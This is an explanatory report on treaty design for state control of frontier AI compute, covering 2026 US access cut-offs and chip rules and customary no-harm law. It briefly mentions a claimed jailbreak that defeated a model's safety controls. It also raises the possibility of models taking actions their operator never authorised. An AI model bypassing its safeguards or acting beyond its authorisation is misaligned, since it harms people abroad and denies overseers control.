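# Designing treaties on state control of frontier AI compute that affects other countries

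## What upstream control of compute is and how it reaches other states

Compute is the processing power that artificial intelligence runs on. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems need a lot of it, so they connect specialised chips in very large buildings and operate them as one machine. A few states can decide whether and how these machines run, because the buildings are on their territory, their law binds the companies in charge, or the chips cannot leave the factory without their permission. Hospitals, banks and ministries in other countries use the same machines daily but have no say in those decisions. No treaty governs the relationship between the states that control the machines and the states whose institutions use them.

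In 2026 the United States used this power twice, with immediate effects on other governments. In June it cut foreigners off from two AI models. In November it extended its chip controls to computing power rented over the internet. Anyone drafting a treaty on the subject has to account for both events, which relied on different kinds of control.

### Clusters, training and use

A frontier compute cluster is a set of linked AI chips large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text, images and code and adjust the weights slightly at each step. This takes weeks or months, and the chips must exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them close together on fast connections. To run the trained model for users, a process called inference, the operator loads the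 weights onto chips and feeds in the users' requests. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and the operator can place copies in several countries.

Halting inference affects other states sooner than halting training. A foreign hospital can lose, within hours, a service it already uses, whereas halting a training run delays a model that nobody abroad has used yet.

Two units recur in proposals to regulate compute. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent expresses the capacity of a cluster as a number of H100 chips, a model that the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022; a newer chip that works twice as fast counts as two. The relation resembles that of kilowatt-hours to kilowatts: FLOP measure work done, H100-equivalents the size of the plant. An H100 can perform about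 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, though in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose 100,000 of them run for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their top speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Engineers and governments also describe sites by their electrical power in megawatts, but converting megawatts into FLOP requires knowing the chips' generation.

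Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, which the company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 AI chips and a power demand of 300 megawatts. They also found that the leading system's power demand had doubled about once a year since 2019. If that pace held, the leading system at the end of 2026 would draw roughly 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement, but it makes a one-gigawatt campus a realistic object for a treaty.

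The evidence on how compute is spread among countries is rougher. In the same dataset, the United States held about 75 per cent of the computing performance and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and companies have reasons to hide what they own, so these shares are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. University of Oxford researchers, whose count The New York Times published in June 2025, found large AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Ownership is therefore much more concentrated than location, and treaty drafters who rely on where data centres are will misjudge who can switch them off.

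### Where the power comes from

Upstream control is a state's power to decide whether and how a cluster runs. It has three sources, and any state that holds one of them is an upstream state.

Territory is the most familiar basis for control. The host state, where the cluster stands, grants the building permit and the grid connection, and it can inspect or close the site. It can also demand information. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

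A state can control compute abroad through its jurisdiction over the operator. The operator's home state can order the company that runs the cluster to stop serving someone. The location of the machines hardly matters, because the company controls the software and can comply from its own offices. When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, obeyed such an order in June 2026, it asked Amazon's cloud division to withdraw the models from "all users in all regions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

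Restricting chip supply affects a data centre over months, whereas an order to its operator can take effect within hours. A state that licenses exports of AI chips can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or change its licensing policy. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised its policy on licences for chip sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, American law also covers certain chips made in foreign factories, and these chips stay under American control after a foreign manufacturer has built them into servers. Refusing a licence doesn't shut down a running data centre, but it deprives the site of chips for replacement and expansion.

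One cluster can have several upstream states. If a Singaporean company operates a data centre in Malaysia with American-licensed chips, Malaysia, Singapore and the United States can each interrupt the service, so none of them alone can promise that it will continue. An agreement with the host state therefore only partly protects a dependent state, meaning one that relies on a cluster or can be harmed by it without controlling it. The dependent state would want every upstream state to sign.

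### What crosses the border

The most common effect is loss of access. An upstream state cuts off foreign users, or lets them stay only if they prove their identity, obtain a licence, or make promises about who else will benefit. These conditions can do nearly as much damage as a cutoff, because a hospital or bank that cannot count on having a service next year will hesitate to rely on it.

Models running on a cluster can also cause harm in other countries. A user may direct a model to break into computers abroad, or the model may take actions that its operator never authorised. Someone may steal or publish the weights, after which the model runs on other people's machines and no government can recall it. Experts in AsiaOne's report warned that models of the kind covered by the June order could greatly speed up sophisticated cyberattacks, especially on banks with old and interconnected systems.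 This is a forecast, though a widely shared one. Proof would be difficult under a treaty because the operator holds the records that would link an attack to a cluster.

Data centres can also affect neighbouring states through their use of electricity and water. A campus that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as Estonia. If two countries share a grid, a load of that size in one can raise prices or reduce reserves in the other. A site that cools its chips by evaporation takes water that a downstream neighbour may rely on. These effects are limited to states that share a grid, river or aquifer, whereas a cut-off or a cyberattack can reach any country with an internet connection.

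### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. Until then, American export controls had dealt with chips and the tools for making them. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the first such measure against particular AI models.

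The order cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, that would let users find weaknesses in software with Fable 5. A well-known figure had claimed on the social network X on 10 June to have defeated the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, that rival models had a similar ability to find minor bugs, and that such a flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. A US official confirmed the directive to Reuters but did not give the grounds for it in that report. The only account of the reason therefore comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.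 Governments abroad had no means of finding out whether the danger was slight or serious.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also shut out Americans because Anthropic had no citizenship check in place. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company post that LBC reproduced in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. An online service can usually detect where a request comes from but not the user's nationality, and Anthropic's customers shared the same cloud systems. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everybody, though its other models stayed available. Dean Ball, a former White House official, said users should now expect to have to prove their citizenship.

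The interruption seems to have lasted at least a week. Anthropic said on the first night that it was working to restore access as soon as possible, but *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, still described the ban in the present tense on 19 June. The article is less detailed than the Reuters report, but it covers the allied reaction. The order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan or the United Kingdom, all close US partners. Some 200 institutions in 15 countries had been testing the frontier model for vulnerabilities with Anthropic's permission, and their work stopped immediately. At the G7 summit that week, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the ban a "wake-up call" and criticised it as "strictly nationalist" in some regards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney,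 warned against accepting the decision without finding other sources of AI. European officials promoted the French developer Mistral as a European alternative.

The G7 governments also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with tiers of access. It would have spared allies the worst effects of what happened in June. But if the state that controls the models also decides each partner's tier, it can later downgrade a partner and leave it without that protection.

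According to Anthropic, Washington acted to prevent harm that might spread through a model, but the loss of those 200 testers also stopped foreign institutions from looking for weaknesses that attackers might exploit. A treaty that banned all cut-offs would prevent a government from cutting off access to a dangerous model, while one that allowed any cut-off in the name of security would not have changed what happened on 12 June.

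### The chip-access rule of November 2026

Five months later the United States used its control over chips. For years it had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department had allowed this because its earlier guidance held that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the customer and so exports nothing (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

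The department announced the change on 15 November in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Bureau's term for AI. The rule's stated purpose is to ensure that nobody can get around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Unusually, the release states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November.

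Its central provision covers how the chips are used after sale. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them; The Vanguard USA, citing the news site TechCrunch, gave 750. That is under half a per cent of the chips at Colossus in early 2025, so the rule applies even to data centres far too small to count as frontier clusters.

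Several features stretch its reach:

- Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split its capacity to stay under the limit, as Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- A new use can bring old chips under the rule. If a foreign data centre later begins to serve restricted customers above the limit, it needs American permission for chips it has already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
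- The rule looks past the direct customer to companies that train or supply models for a restricted one, a point that Katten stressed in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- If the data centre cannot or will not share enough information about its checks on customers, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if their operators file a report.

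The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities; the other law firms' summaries name only the five. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments monthly. The Bureau decides all other cases individually. This puts pressure on governments as well as companies, because the Bureau weighs how good the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American enforcement. The department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions.

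The rule's legal basis is contested. WilmerHale noted that the Bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act itself. In the preamble, the Bureau asserts that an older control on exports "for" a Chinese company had always covered some of these arrangements, such as those in which the company used more than half of a data centre's computing. Holland & Knight report that the Bureau advised firms in breach to come forward. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deployments contestable. An operator in Kuala Lumpur could learn in November 2026 that a contract it had thought lawful might have been a violation from the start.

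Upstream control can delay AI projects in dependent states and hold up their financing. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, expected delays of months for new projects by companies with Chinese links, and said that lenders would wait until they knew when the chips would arrive. He said the curbs would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects. Firms that rent from an American cloud provider would be less affected.

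A government that owns its data centre removes at most one upstream state's control over its compute. After seeing Fable 5 go offline in June, a government might sensibly decide to build its own data centre, but in the five named countries it would now need an American licence for the chips. If it rents from an American company instead, it is again exposed to the kind of order that Anthropic received.

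Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. Yet President Xi Jinping received President Trump warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. China also had leverage through minerals that chipmakers and other industries need. The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later that month. An analyst told CNA that the rule might serve Washington as a "fresh bargaining chip". If he is right, talks between the US and China could change the terms on which Malaysia or Brazil obtains computing power.

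Those terms have already changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. The repeal also removed the standing control on exports of model weights. A future cut-off like the one in June would presumably again come as an individual order to a company, without a published rule that foreign users could read beforehand.

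### An invented case: the campus in H

The following invented case is deliberately simple. State H hosts a one-gigawatt campus, which is a frontier compute cluster by any definition. A company from state O runs the campus, and O also licenses the chips. O is therefore an upstream state through both the company and the chip supply, while H is one through its territory. State D, a neighbour of H, has no upstream control. Its hospitals use a model on the campus to read scans, its banks use the same model to screen payments for fraud, and its university laboratories rent chips there to train their own models. D and H also share an electricity grid and a river, which supplies the campus's cooling water.

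If O sends the company an order like that of 12 June, the scans in D stop that evening. H may object, since its own users also lose the service, but it cannot restore the service. Even if H seized the buildings, it would lack the company's software and staff. If O instead adopts a rule like that of November, the company may need O's permission to rent a thousand H100-equivalents to a customer from a country O distrusts. This could apply even to chips the company installed years ago, and even if H welcomes the customer.

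H has powers that O lacks. During a heatwave, it can order the campus to use less electricity, which leaves D's banks without fraud checks for the day. It can also let the campus run at full power, which raises electricity bills for D's households and lowers the river. If someone uses a model on the campus to break into D's payment network, the evidence is on servers in H, held by a company subject to O's authority.

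D's hospitals, banks and laboratories have contracts with the company. D itself has no agreement with H or O about the campus, so it can complain to either of them only under the general rules that bind all states.

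## What international law already requires of the controlling state

The general rules that D can invoke against H and O belong to customary international law. Custom consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The most useful rule for D is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm in other states. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state that took all reasonable measures has complied even if harm occurs. Under this rule D has a good claim against H over the river and a disputed one over a cyberattack from the campus. It has hardly any claim against O if O orders the company to switch off the hospitals' model.

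### Four disputes that shaped the rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in the United States. The two governments went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, identifies this award as the first recognition of the rule. H would have to answer for a campus it does not own, as Canada did for the private smelter.

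The *Corfu Channel* case applied the idea beyond pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the minefield and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It also allowed the victim state to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence, because that state cannot investigate on foreign soil. D would need to rely on such evidence after an attack on its payment network, since the records are on servers in H.

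Neither decision settled whether a neighbour can stop a project before it does harm. Spain tried to do so in the *Lac Lanoux* arbitration of 1957. France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees to generate electricity, and to return the same amount to the river before it crossed into Spain. Spain argued that France needed its consent. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, but could then go ahead without an agreement. D can therefore insist that H listen to its objections to the campus's cooling system, but it cannot veto the system. H's position is weaker than France's in one respect, because water that evaporates in a cooling tower does not return to the river.

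A neighbouring state needs to know what a project will do before consultation can be of much use to it. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court said that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, but it left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina before informing the two countries' river commission, although a 1975 treaty required it to inform the commission first. The Court held that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate. But Argentina had not shown that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully, so the Court found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution. It ordered neither compensation nor closure, and the mill kept operating.

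D could thus prove that H had skipped every procedural step, and the neighbouring campus could still remain unchanged. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), Jutta Brunnée, dean of law at the University of Toronto, finds this split between procedure and substance unconvincing. States assess risks and warn their neighbours to prevent harm, so in her view a state that does neither may already have breached the duty of prevention.

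### Duties before any harm occurs

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives the fullest statement of these duties. The Commission is a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. Its articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state. They require the "state of origin", meaning the state that has the activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk.

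"Significant" harm must be measurable and more than detectable, but it need not be "serious". The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. It is judged by what a properly informed observer would have known, so H could not excuse itself by saying the company had told it nothing. The duty continues after the site opens. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Similarly, a data centre might become more dangerous when its operator loads a more capable model.

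These articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them, according to their rapporteur in Pemmaraju (2023), *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Courts give the articles weight where they match what states do and accept as law, and much less otherwise.

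When a campus has several upstream states, D must also work out which of them owes the duty. The International Law Commission gave priority to territory, so D would turn first to H. If several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply, and they must act jointly where appropriate. On this reading, O also has a duty because it has jurisdiction over the company. O's power over the chips is a weaker basis for that duty, because a licence does not determine what the operator runs each day.

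Developing countries had misgivings about this emphasis on territory. According to Pemmaraju, they were thinking of the Bhopal gas disaster in India, where the American corporation Union Carbide controlled the plant. A host state in that position may have no real control over the risks and no way to discover them. A 1989 draft made the state of origin accountable only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. H has the same difficulty because it can read the campus's electricity meter but cannot tell from the reading what a model is doing.

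The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 is not binding, but D could use several parts of it. H cannot excuse itself by pointing to other users of the river, because the opinion requires states to assess cumulative effects, and a duty can arise even where nobody can identify each state's share of the harm. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state owes. According to Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, the Court also requires states to pass and enforce laws, actively seek scientific information, assess the impact of projects, and notify and consult others, with some allowance for their different capabilities.

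The opinion also addresses the weakness that *Pulp Mills* exposed. A state that fails to act with due diligence may breach its duty "whether that act causes harm or not". Brunnée concludes that an injured state can demand an end to the breach without proving causation, but must prove it to get compensation. However, the Court was answering a question about greenhouse gases, and it stressed that it was stating existing law. Whether the same reasoning applies to software is a separate question.

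### Arguments for applying the rule to AI

The simplest argument relies on *Corfu Channel*, because the Court's wording was not limited to mines or pollution. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) counts more than 25 states that have called due diligence in cyberspace a binding obligation. They include France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and most of them cite *Corfu Channel*. If H must not knowingly let hackers on its territory attack D, that duty should still apply when the hackers use an AI model.

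Walton, in *Duties Owed* (2017), relies instead on the duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm. She argues that this duty has always covered more than environmental harm, since states have also made claims over damage from space objects and from misfired weapons and mines. On her account, harm can be intangible, and the link between the activity and the harm must be close but need not be physical. Liability would follow from the harm itself, without proof of a wrongful act, so D would not have to show that H was careless. But Walton wrote about state-sponsored attacks, such as the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States attributed to North Korea, and her argument is harder to apply to a private customer who misuses a campus in H.

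Due diligence also depends on what a state can reasonably do. *From Compute to Coercion* points out that states can do a good deal about compute, because cloud companies can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. The paper proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations, where these apply, by regulating such companies in proportion to the risk. A government that could have required customer checks at modest cost, and did not, would find it hard to claim that it had taken all reasonable measures. However, a stricter duty to prevent misuse has a drawback for D, because it gives H and O more reason to exclude foreign customers they cannot check.

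*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a different argument, based on human rights. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if delay could have irreversible consequences. The paper argues that this is now a general principle of international law and covers any threat to human existence. It adds that the right to life obliges states to protect life as well as not to take it. It concludes that states must therefore regulate AI now, even though experts disagree about how likely it is to cause human extinction. If this argument is right, D would not have to wait for damage and trace it to a particular cluster.

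Both premises are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. The Court's climate opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence in protecting the environment, which is narrower than a general duty to regulate every dangerous technology. States owe human-rights duties mainly to people under their own jurisdiction, and using a model that O's company runs in H does not obviously bring D's citizens under O's jurisdiction. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns extinction, so it might support a demand that O supervise the training of dangerous models but would not restore fraud screening at D's banks. O could also cite it as a reason to switch a model off.

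### Arguments against

The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose this wording to exclude harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the stockpile will explode but not the possibility that someone will later use the weapons in a war.

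The cooling water and electrical load of a campus clearly pass this test, but a model's weights are more like weapons that someone may later choose to fire. D's lawyers could reply that a model that breaks into computers without being instructed to resembles the explosion, because the hazard is inherent in what the site contains. No court has ruled on that argument. The International Law Commission's later principles on allocating losses would not help either, because they have the same scope.

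The limit applies to the articles but does not necessarily apply to custom as a whole. To go beyond it, D needs evidence that states accept a wider duty, and states disagree about whether one exists in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, Argentina and Israel deny that due diligence is binding in this field, and New Zealand is not yet convinced that it is. The United Kingdom argues that no specific customary rule exists yet, since states describe due diligence as a non-binding norm. The United States says it has not found the state practice and legal conviction that a general obligation would require.

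The American position matters most because American companies run so many of the large clusters. Even if a customary rule formed, a state that had consistently objected while it was forming could claim an exemption. The older cases also provide less support for such a rule than they appear to. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* notes that Albania had conceded the principle in *Corfu Channel*, so the parties never argued about it, and that *Pulp Mills* concerned environmental law. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. Of the states that regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding, only Costa Rica and Norway refer to the principle of transboundary harm that Walton relies on.

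D would have trouble proving causation even if every state accepted the duty. Under the climate opinion, reparation depends on a "causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, as China Daily reported. Suppose D's payment network fails after an intrusion, and investigators find that the attacker used an AI model. D has to show that the attacker used the model running on the campus in H, not a copy elsewhere, and its proof depends on the company's logs. It may also have to show that the attack would have failed without the model, which is difficult because skilled hackers broke into banks before such models existed. *Corfu Channel* would let a court draw inferences if the logs were missing, but it offers little help in showing that the attacker needed the model.

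### A comparison with solar geoengineering

Lawyers who write about solar geoengineering also have to apply the no-harm rule to damage that has not happened yet. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) divides the rule into two duties. One concerns harm that has already occurred, and courts have enforced it consistently. The other requires states to prevent future harm, and Sulyok argues that it already restricts geoengineering without any treaty. On the most demanding reading, states would have to forgo any technology incompatible with that duty. When she published the article in May 2025, no court had found a breach of the preventive duty without material harm. The Court's opinion two months later strengthened her position, but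 it was only advisory.

AI fits this reasoning less well. Spraying would physically affect rainfall and the ozone layer, and Sulyok can cite high-confidence findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to show that some of the harm is foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable scientific consensus exists on whether AI threatens human existence.

Geoengineering offers one close parallel to D's dependence on the campus. If states sprayed aerosols for decades and then stopped, temperatures would jump, which is known as termination shock. Other countries would be harmed by the end of something they had adapted to, much as D's hospitals would be if they had reorganised their radiology around a model and then lost it. But termination shock would reach other countries through the atmosphere, whereas O's order reaches D by ending a service. The physical-consequences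 test could therefore cover termination shock, but almost certainly not O's order.

### The campus, the river and the grid

D's strongest claim concerns water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. If the campus turned one gigawatt of electricity into heat and removed all of it by evaporation, it would consume:

1,000 megajoules per second ÷ 2.4 megajoules per kilogram ≈ 417 kilograms, or 0.4 cubic metres, of water per second

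If the river carried 200 cubic metres per second, D could barely measure the loss. If a drought cut the flow to four cubic metres per second, the campus would take a tenth of it, and farmers downstream in D could probably show significant harm. H would therefore owe D notice, consultation and an impact assessment that covered dry years. The UN Watercourses Convention sets out a detailed notice procedure for its parties. If H approved three more campuses on the same river, it would have to assess their combined effect.

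The campus could harm D through the shared grid in two ways. If it suddenly drew more power than the lines could carry and caused a blackout in D, the harm would be physical and measurable. If its demand only raised the market price of electricity, D's households would pay more. That harm is closer to the economic effects that the Commission left out, so D would have to look for protection in whatever agreement governs the grid.

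After a cyberattack from the campus, D should notify H immediately so that H can no longer deny knowing about it. The voluntary UN norm would then call on H to take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end the activity. But H can only cut the power to the campus, which would also stop the scans in D's hospitals, or ask O to act. O could order the company to suspend a single customer, which would do far less damage. If O takes the American view of due diligence in cyberspace, however, it will deny that customary international law obliges it to do so.

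### No general duty to supply compute

If O sends the company an order like that of 12 June 2026, and patients in D suffer because doctors read their scans late, D could argue that O foresaw and caused the harm. But the no-harm rule concerns activities that send harm across a border, whereas O has withdrawn a service. The Commission's exclusion of economic policy also weakens D's argument.

The Court considered a similar question in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had reduced aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota and then imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not find that these measures breached the customary ban on intervention in another state's affairs. In its view, a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. The two countries had such a treaty, and the Court held that the embargo breached it. The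 case is the best available evidence of what an access guarantee could add, because the treaty prohibited an embargo that custom allowed. D's case under custom would be stronger if O threatened a cut-off to dictate D's foreign policy, since the ban covers coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself. Even then, D could not be confident of winning after the 1986 judgment.

The customary duty to cooperate does not fill the gap. It concerns the protection of the environment, and states may choose how to fulfil it. As Foster explains, they must make good-faith efforts at collective action but need not conclude a treaty. States that wanted to promise each other technology have done so in writing. The climate opinion cites the Paris Agreement of 2015, which requires its parties to strengthen cooperation on developing and transferring technology. Under the same agreement, developed countries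 "shall" provide money to developing ones, and the Court relied on that word in holding that the duty to provide money is legally binding. No such agreement covers computing power. World Trade Organization rules restrict bans on exports of goods among its members, but they contain a security exception.

### The gaps a treaty must fill

A treaty that left out access would omit the one matter on which D has almost no rights today. The parties would have to write the access guarantee from scratch, including the grounds for cutting off access, the notice users receive and the procedure for reviewing a cut-off.

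Drafters addressing harm from AI systems need not resolve the dispute about due diligence in cyberspace, because a state that denies a customary duty can still accept the same duty by treaty. The treaty should therefore include an express duty of due diligence and define harm to include the loss of data, money and essential services, even without physical damage. It should also specify minimum measures, such as customer checks and records, so that the parties do not leave the question of what is reasonable until after harm occurs.

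The treaty should give each upstream state the duties it is able to carry out. H can regulate the site, its water and its electricity, while O can give orders to the company. If both promise only "all appropriate measures", each can blame the other. The treaty also has to require that logs be preserved and disclosed to an agreed body, and allow that body to draw conclusions against a state that withholds them.

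For rivers and grids, the drafters can build on customary law by setting deadlines, specifying what impact assessments must contain, and establishing who pays when the campus's demand raises prices. They should state that existing customary duties still apply. Otherwise H might argue that D gave up its claims over the river in return for access to the campus.

The treaty must also name a court or tribunal. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and Argentina could sue Uruguay there because their 1975 treaty allowed it. Without a similar clause, either H or O could refuse to take a dispute before any judge, even one about the river.

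## How far a compute cluster resembles a dam on a shared river

D's best claim under existing law concerns the river it shares with H, because states have developed rules for shared rivers over more than a century of disputes. Treating the whole campus as a dam, with H and O upstream and D downstream, works for some of the campus's effects on D but is a poor guide to a cut-off like that of 12 June.

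Nobody appears to have applied river law to compute access, so the comparison with a dam is new and specialists in that law have not tested it. The closest work is the preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*. It draws on 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025 and applies the law of transboundary harm to their environmental effects, such as water stress, but does not address access. Writers who discuss access usually compare compute with oil or nuclear technology.

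River law has two main principles, the no-harm rule and equitable and reasonable utilisation. The second entitles each state to a fair share of the river's uses, judged by factors such as population, need and available alternatives. Both are arguably customary law, according to a Just Security article on Himalayan rivers. Meshel, writing on freshwater disputes, finds the relation between them unsettled and argues that the no-harm rule should prevail. This uncertainty matters because an upstream state that wants to build a dam can cite its fair share while its downstream neighbour cites harm.

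### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

In 2011 Ethiopia began building a very large hydroelectric dam on the Blue Nile, the tributary that brings Egypt the most water. The Nile provides over 98 per cent of Egypt's renewable water, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026). In 1959 Egypt and Sudan divided the river, with 55.5 billion cubic metres a year for Egypt and 18.5 billion for Sudan. Ethiopia never joined that agreement, as The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026) notes. The new reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, as much as both annual shares combined. Water that drives a turbine continues downstream, so the danger to Egypt lies mainly in the years of filling and in droughts, when Ethiopia might hold water back.

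The leaders of Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed the *Agreement on Declaration of Principles* in 2015, four years after construction of the dam began. Much of the agreement is what D would want from H. The three countries agreed to prevent significant harm and to provide data for joint studies, and the downstream countries got priority in buying the dam's electricity.

The Nile agreement's weakness was its timing. The parties were to agree on rules for the first filling "in parallel with the construction", within 15 months of the start of two studies. No clause expressly required Ethiopia to wait for these rules before filling the reservoir, and any delay in starting the studies also delayed the deadline. The parties were also to agree on rules for annual operation, but the dam's owner could "adjust" these from time to time. If negotiations failed, the three countries could "jointly" request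 mediation or conciliation, so any one of them could block it. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, observed that the text left the actual procedures to be negotiated later. Brookings' *The limits of the new "Nile Agreement"* (2015) added that the agreement covered only the dam and left the sharing of the Nile unresolved.

American mediation produced a draft agreement five years later. An Egyptian foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *What Does Cairo Want from Washington?* (2026), said Egypt and Sudan sent delegations to the White House in February 2020 to sign it and that Ethiopia stayed away. Ethiopia began filling the reservoir that July without a binding agreement. Talks froze in 2024, and Ethiopia inaugurated the dam in September 2025.

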